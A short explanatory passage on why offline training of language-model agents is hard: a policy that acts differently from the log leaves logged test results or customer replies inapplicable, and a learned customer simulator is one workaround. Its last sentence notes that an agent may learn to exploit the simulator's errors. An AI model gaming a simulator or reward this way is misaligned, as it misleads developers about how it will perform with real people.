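Offline training is harder when a language model acts as an agent, because the state then includes replies from people, websites or software tools as well as the model's own text. If the learned policy edits a different file from the one in the log, the logged test results no longer apply. If it asks a customer a different question, the log does not contain the customer's answer.

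For a programming task, developers can restore the original files and rerun the tests, so the agent can practise in the states its own actions produce. They cannot restart a conversation with a real customer. They can train a second model to play the customer, but the agent may learn to exploit that model's errors, as a policy can with any learned simulator.
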